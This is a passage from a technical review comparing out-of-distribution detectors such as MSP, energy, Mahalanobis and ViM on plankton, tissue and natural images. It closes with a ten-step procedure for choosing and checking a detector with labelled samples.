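Specialised images do not always defeat MSP. Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, compared 22 post-hoc detectors on images from Daya Bay in China. They trained classifiers on 54 classes, including jellyfish, which can clog the water intake of a nuclear power plant. Another 26 classes of rarer or less important plankton served as near-OOD data. The far-OOD data came in two groups, one of bubbles, particles and other debris from the same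 collection, and one of ordinary computer-vision datasets such as house numbers. The AUROCs, in per cent, were:

| Score | Other plankton | Bubbles and particles | Unrelated datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 96.3 | 97.6 | 99.97 |
| fDBD | 95.4 | 95.1 | 96.7 |
| KNN | 94.9 | 95.2 | 98.1 |
| Energy | 94.7 | 87.5 | 94.1 |
| MSP | 94.4 | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 93.4 | 96.7 | 99.98 |

ViM performs best overall, as it does on the medical images, but on other plankton MSP is less than two points behind it and ahead of Mahalanobis. The gaps are wider for bubbles and particles. With a threshold that accepts 95% of the known plankton, ViM also accepts 14% of this debris, MSP 37% and energy 57%. A laboratory that mainly wants to filter out debris therefore has a stronger reason to choose ViM than one looking for unfamiliar species.

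These results are somewhat optimistic because Han and colleagues trained nine network architectures and reported each detector on the one where it performed best, choosing separately for the near-OOD and far-OOD tests. For example, energy's result on other plankton comes from a DenseNet-121, while its far-OOD results come from a vision transformer. Someone with a single network may not be able to reproduce the whole row, and part of energy's drop on bubbles may be due to the change of network.

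### When AUROC falls below 50%

A preprint by Wisell and Sekeh (2026), *SABRE*, keeps the network fixed and changes the images. The network is CLIP ViT-B/16, an encoder trained on images paired with text. For the test on natural images, the known classes are 100 ImageNet classes. For the first two tissue tests, they are five types of tissue from colorectal samples, and three other types serve as new classes. NCT-CRC is the main collection, and CRC-VAL has the same classes but comes from different scanners and sites. GCHTID contains stomach tissue, divided into known and new classes in the same way. The table gives AUROCs in per cent:

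| New-class test | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 87.9 | 98.5 | 93.1 |
| NCT-CRC | 29.9 | 43.6 | 79.6 |
| CRC-VAL | 34.9 | 67.7 | 70.8 |
| GCHTID | 40.5 | 51.4 | 53.5 |

MSP's 29.9% on NCT-CRC is well below the 50% expected by chance. A random image of known tissue has a higher MSP than a random image of new tissue only 29.9% of the time, so the detector tends to accept new tissue before known tissue.

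An inverted score still contains information, because reversing its sign would turn 29.9% into 70.1%. But a user needs labelled examples to know that the score is inverted, and the reversal may work only for those new classes. On iNaturalist, for example, the reversed MSP would score 12.1%. Discarding the detector is safer unless there is good evidence that future unknown inputs will behave the same way.

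Not every confidence-based score inverts on tissue. Energy has an AUROC of 67.7% on CRC-VAL, about three points behind Mahalanobis. Wisell and Sekeh write that the same pattern recurs on all five encoders they tested, but the effect is much weaker in their results for the other encoders. On NCT-CRC, MSP's AUROC is 49.3% with a larger CLIP model, and 65.3% and 56.6% with SigLIP and SigLIP2, two other encoders trained on images and text. A Mahalanobis-type detector still leads on NCT-CRC with each of these three encoders, at least 16 points ahead of MSP and energy.

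The cause of the inversion is also uncertain, because the preprint describes MSP in two ways, one using a linear classifier trained on the known classes and the other using the similarity between an image and the text of each class name. In the second case, a low AUROC might mean that CLIP does not connect the names of tissue types with their appearance, and a classifier trained on tissue might not have this problem.

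### Weighting detectors by a labelled sample

Wisell and Sekeh propose measuring each detector on a small labelled sample from the new setting and giving it the weight

w = max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

with AUROC written as a fraction. An AUROC of 0.80 gives a weight of 0.60, and 0.55 gives 0.10. Anything at or below 0.50 gives zero, which removes the detector.

Before combining the detectors, they convert each score to a common scale, the share of known sample images that look less unusual than the new image. They then take the weighted average. Suppose Mahalanobis has an AUROC of 0.80 on the sample and MSP has 0.30:

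| Image | Mahalanobis | MSP | Equal weights | Weights from the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known tissue | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| New tissue | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.9 |

Higher values mean more unusual data. With equal weights, the known tissue scores slightly higher than the new tissue. The weights from the sample exclude MSP, and the new tissue then scores higher, as it should.

SABRE adds three language-model agents to this calculation. One chooses which detector to run next on an image, with a limit of three in the main tests. Another summarises the evidence so far, and the third manages the weights and writes advice based on earlier errors. A set of comparisons on NCT-CRC shows how much the agents contribute:

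| Method | Detectors run per image | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 1 | 79.9% |
| All nine detectors, weights from the sample | 9 | 78.7% |
| Detectors picked at random, weights from the sample | 2.3 | 76.6% |
| Detectors picked by SABRE's agents, weights from the sample | 2.6 | 76.3% |
| All nine detectors, equal weights | 9 | 68.6% |

The weights raise the full pool's result by ten points. The agents' choices do no better than random ones, as Wisell and Sekeh acknowledge. About 43% of the agents' calls on this dataset went to MSP and MCM (a score based on class names), which both had a weight of zero, so those calls could not affect the result.

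The comparison leaves out the simplest rule: run only the detector with the highest AUROC on the sample. Five of the nine detectors are Mahalanobis or close relatives of it, and their AUROCs on NCT-CRC were between 75.1% and 79.6% in the main detector comparison. Any one of them alone would probably have matched SABRE, without a language model.

Combining scores helps only if they make different mistakes and each is right more often than wrong. Five similar detectors give mostly the same information, and a detector that ranks the data backwards cancels out the good ones. Ready-made combinations can have the same problem, as with ViM, which adds the energy score to a residual. Gutbrod and colleagues found that ViM did much worse than the residual alone on surgical images with a moderate amount of smoke, where energy's AUROC was 23.7%.

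Weighting detectors cannot help when none of them works. On the stomach tissue of GCHTID, the best single detector reached 52.1% in the final test, and SABRE reached 51.4%. The NCT-CRC result also benefits from easy calibration. The new-class images in the labelled sample came from the same three tissue types as those in the test, but a hospital cannot collect examples of a tissue type it does not expect.

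### How many labelled images are enough

An AUROC from a small sample is only an estimate. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives its approximate standard error. If *A* is the true AUROC as a fraction and the sample has *n* images to accept and *n* to reject, then

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / n²

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). The 95% margin is about 1.96 standard errors on either side. For a true AUROC of 75%, this gives:

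| Images on each side | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 25 | 13.6 points |
| 75 | 7.8 points |
| 250 | 4.3 points |

Twenty-five in-distribution and 25 out-of-distribution images are enough to detect a badly inverted detector. At an AUROC of 30%, the margin of error is about 15 points, so the interval runs from roughly 15% to 45%, all below chance. A milder inversion needs more images. Energy's AUROC of 43.6% on NCT-CRC has a margin of 16 points with 25 images of each kind and 5 points with 250, so only the larger sample would distinguish it from 50%.

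Detectors with similar scores are harder to rank. On NCT-CRC, Mahalanobis leads SMAP by only 1.5 points. SMAP is a variant that fits a separate covariance matrix to each group of similar classes and adds information from captions. Testing both detectors on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually difficult sample lowers both scores. If each AUROC is about 75% and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the margin of error on their difference is about 6 points with 25 in-distribution and 25 out-of-distribution images, and 1.9 points with 250 of each. Even the larger sample is therefore too small to resolve a 1.5-point gap.

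Wisell and Sekeh varied the size of their labelled sample from 50 to 250 images in total. SABRE's AUROC was 78.1% with 50 labels and 72.0% with 200, so more labels did not steadily improve it. They write that the weights ruled out all four inverted detectors at every size, but their results show only three ruled out at 100 labels. Such variation is a reason not to choose a detector because of a narrow lead.

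### Choosing without labels from the new setting

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *MetaOOD* to predict the best detector from past results. They start with the AUROCs of 11 detectors on pairs of known and new-class datasets. A language model turns a short description of each dataset and detector into numbers, and a regression model learns to predict the AUROCs from those numbers. For a new pair, MetaOOD chooses the detector with the highest predicted AUROC, without running any of the 11.

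MetaOOD trained its regression on pairs with CIFAR-10 as the known data and tested it on 24 pairs with CIFAR-100, ImageNet or FashionMNIST. Its choices ranked better on average than the 11 alternatives, which included always using MSP, choosing at random and averaging all the detectors. Averaging did poorly, as it did on tissue. GPT-4o mini, which received only the descriptions, did fairly well by always choosing OpenMax, a detector that models how far an image's logits lie from the centre of each class.

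The choice of detector depends on the known data as well as the new images. With iNaturalist as the new-class set, Mahalanobis has an AUROC of 99.6% when the known images are FashionMNIST clothing, but only 61.2% when they are ImageNet photographs. OpenMax scores about 94% in both cases.

Past results are useful only if they come from similar conditions. Qin and colleagues report 61.5% for KNN on ImageNet against textures, while Karmacharya and colleagues measured 97.4% for the same task on a ResNet-50. A description of the data such as "photographs of 1,000 classes" cannot account for a difference caused by the network or the software. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that MetaOOD depends on similar past datasets, and they would like a future version to return "I do not know" when there are none. Their test also contains no medical or other specialist images. *M3OOD* (2025) extends the approach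 to multimodal data, but it too relies on labelled results from earlier datasets.

Another option is to make new classes out of known ones. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, use this idea to choose a detector's settings:

1. Remove some known classes at random and retrain the network on the rest.
2. Treat the removed classes as new and measure the detector's AUROC with different settings.
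3. Repeat this with other random choices, and keep the settings with the best average.
4. Use those settings with the original network.

OpenOOD usually tunes detectors with real OOD images. With this method instead, the average near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs for ReAct, ASH and KNN, which each have one setting, fell by at most 1.7 points, and some rose. The loss was larger for detectors with more settings. PLF, which reshapes activations with a seven-setting function, fell from 95.3% to 91.9% on the far-OOD images for ImageNet-1K.

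Random noise is easier to obtain than other artificial OOD images, but tuning on it is risky. When Mondal and colleagues tuned PLF for CIFAR-100 on noise, its AUROC on handwritten digits was 51.8%, versus 78.7% after tuning on removed classes. For ASH on CIFAR-10, however, tuning on known images with slight adversarial changes worked better than tuning on removed classes on five of six test sets.

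The main drawback of removing classes is having to retrain the network. Mondal and colleagues trained 50 networks for CIFAR-10 alone. The removed classes also come from the same cameras and sites as the remaining ones, so they can't be used to test how a detector will respond to images from another hospital's scanner.

### A procedure for a new setting

1. **Decide what to reject.** Then measure the classifier's accuracy on labelled images from the new setting. If the only concern is wrong labels on known classes, these images already include the examples to reject, and MSP is the first score to test.

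2. **Shortlist detectors that use different information.** MSP, energy, Mahalanobis or KNN, and ViM make a reasonable set. Test them on the exact network that will be used, because a different training recipe can change their order.

3. **Collect images to accept and images to reject.** About 25 of each are enough to look for severe inversion, and 250 of each give a useful comparison. Include several kinds of unwanted image, such as new classes, debris and camera faults, and count the 25 or 250 separately for each kind.

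4. **If there are no examples to reject, simulate them.** Remove some known classes, retrain the network and test the shortlist on the removed classes. Add faults that are easy to produce, such as blur or smoke on the lens, if the detector should reject them. If retraining is too expensive, ViM or Mahalanobis is a sensible provisional choice for medical images, and MLS for varied photographs with many classes. This is a guess from past benchmarks, and the detector should not make decisions without human review until real examples are available.

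5. **Keep some images for a final check.** Use one part of the sample to adjust settings and choose a detector, and another to measure its performance. The winner among several noisy estimates usually looks better than it is.

6. **Rule out detectors that fail.** Calculate AUROC and its margin for each kind of unwanted image. Drop a detector if the interval lies below 50% for a kind that matters, even if its average is high. If the interval includes 50%, collect more images before relying on it.

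7. **Compare the remaining detectors on the same images.** Draw images at random with replacement, calculate the difference in AUROC, and repeat this a thousand times or more. If the middle 95% of the differences includes zero, choose the detector that is cheaper or easier to maintain.

8. **Combine detectors only if it helps.** A weighted combination should beat the best single detector on images that played no part in setting the weights.

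9. **Set the threshold on known images from the new setting.** Check how many known images it rejects and how many unwanted ones it accepts, because AUROC does not show either number.

10. **Keep collecting labels after deployment.** Have someone label a random sample of accepted images as well as the rejected ones, since the rejected images alone cannot show what the detector misses. Repeat the comparison when enough new examples have accumulated, or when the network, camera or scanner changes.
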